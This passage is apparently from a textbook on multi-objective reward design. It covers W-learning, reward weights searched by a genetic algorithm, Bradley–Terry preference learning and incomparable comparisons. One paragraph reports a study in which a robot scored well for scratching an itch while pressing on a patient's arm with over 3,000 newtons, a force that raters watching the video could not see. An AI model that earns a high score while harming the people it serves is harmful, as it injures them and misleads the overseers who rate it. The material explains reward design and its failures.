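Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In each situation, $W$ moves towards the goal's average loss when another goal's action is taken. If that action serves the losing goal as well as its own would, the loss is zero and the goal doesn't need to compete. Humphrys calls the method W-learning. Only the losing goals update, because the winner's own action is taken and its average loss is zero. If the winner updated too, its $W$ would fall towards zero and the competition would never settle on a winner.

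W-learning replaces one set of weights with another, because the sizes of the goals' rewards act as weights. Suppose the trading agent has a health goal that earns 1 per health point and a wealth goal that earns 1 per coin. On a safe road, the health goal loses 15 if the agent travels and the wealth goal loses 150 if it rests, so the agent follows the wealth goal and travels. If the designer raises the health goal's reward to 12 per health point, that goal loses 180 if the agent travels, so the agent rests.

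When there are more than two goals, W-learning can choose a different action than a sum would. Suppose one goal loses 10 if the robot takes action B, and two others lose 6 each if it takes action A. A sum favours B, while W-learning picks A because the largest single loss is 10. This prevents many minor goals from together overriding one that would lose much more, as happened when Tyrrell's animal spent all its time walking. But W-learning always picks the best action for the goal with the largest loss, so the robot can miss good compromises.

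Humphrys tested the method on a simulated robot that carries food to a nest while avoiding predators. He tried five reward sizes for each of three goals, which makes 125 combinations. These are four of the results:

| Reward for food | Reward for reaching the nest | Reward for escaping predators | Food collected per 100 steps | Predators met per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.97 | 0.21 |
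| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.67 | 0.09 |

Raising the reward for escaping predators from 0.5 to 0.7 made the best forager collect hardly any food. Lowering the reward for food to 0.5 then restored most of its performance, which a designer would have had trouble predicting.

Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm to search for reward sizes. It needed a measure of success, so he gave it

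$$\text{fitness} = C_F F - C_P P$$

where $F$ is the food collected per run and $P$ is now the number of predators met. With both coefficients at 1, the best robot collected 3.65 pieces of food per run and met 0.41 predators. With $C_P$ at 100, it collected 2.6 and met none. The goals had learned how strongly to compete in each situation, but Humphrys still chose the exchange rate between food and danger.

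### Learning weights from people's choices

A designer can also show people pairs of outcomes, ask which they prefer and work out the weights from their answers. A common method assumes that a person prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[U(A)-U(B)]}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability is one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as $A$ becomes much better.

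Suppose the trading agent's owner is equally likely to choose 10 health points or 50 coins, but chooses 10 health points over 40 coins 73% of the time. The first result means $10w_2 = 50w_3$. The second means $10w_2 - 40w_3 = 1$, because the formula gives 73% when the difference in utility is 1. The weights are therefore 0.5 on health and 0.1 on wealth, so a health point is again worth 5 coins. This method lets the owner compare definite amounts without having to say what "twice as important" means.

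The designer still decides which attributes to include, whether to fit a straight line or a curve, and which questions to ask. If the agent is alive in every outcome that the owner compares, the survival term cancels out, so any survival weight fits the answers equally well. The designer has to ask about risks of death to find that weight, and the answers may not rise in proportion to the risk, as with surveys on the value of a statistical life.

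People can also judge only what they notice. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* watched videos of robots and judged whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the official scores for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for tasks that involved helping a patient. In one of the patient tasks, a robot that scored well for scratching an itch also pressed on the patient's arm with a force that the video didn't show. The force exceeded 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

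Hand-set weights can also be useful evidence of what a designer wants. Booth and colleagues recommend research on inverse reward design, which treats an expert's reward as this kind of evidence rather than as a complete description. Their results support this approach, since many of the rewards experts wrote were right when food and water were close together but wrong when they were far apart.

When options involve several goals, a person comparing them may be unable to choose. Researchers often discard comparisons where this happens. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a sign that the goals conflict. Its method lets a person answer that the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

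With two goals, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be how much better the first option is on each. The model gives every answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2}+\beta$ |

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ reflects how sensitive they are to conflict. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the first option is better by 3 on both goals, the person has an 88% chance of preferring it. If it is better by 3 on one goal and worse by 3 on the other, they have a 95% chance of answering "incomparable". A model with a single utility would treat the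 options in the second case as equally good.

Drago and colleagues prove that allowing for conflict makes the model harder to fit. With two or more goals, the fitting problem isn't convex for any model that meets their requirements for handling all four answers, so a program may settle on a fit that isn't the best. The designer also has to specify the number of goals, since finding the smallest number that explains a set of answers is computationally intractable in general.

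The designer also still has to choose between the goals. Someone who calls a fast, dangerous drive and a slow, safe one incomparable has not said how much safety they would give up for more speed. A program can learn from such answers which ways of driving are Pareto-optimal, but a person has to pick one of them.
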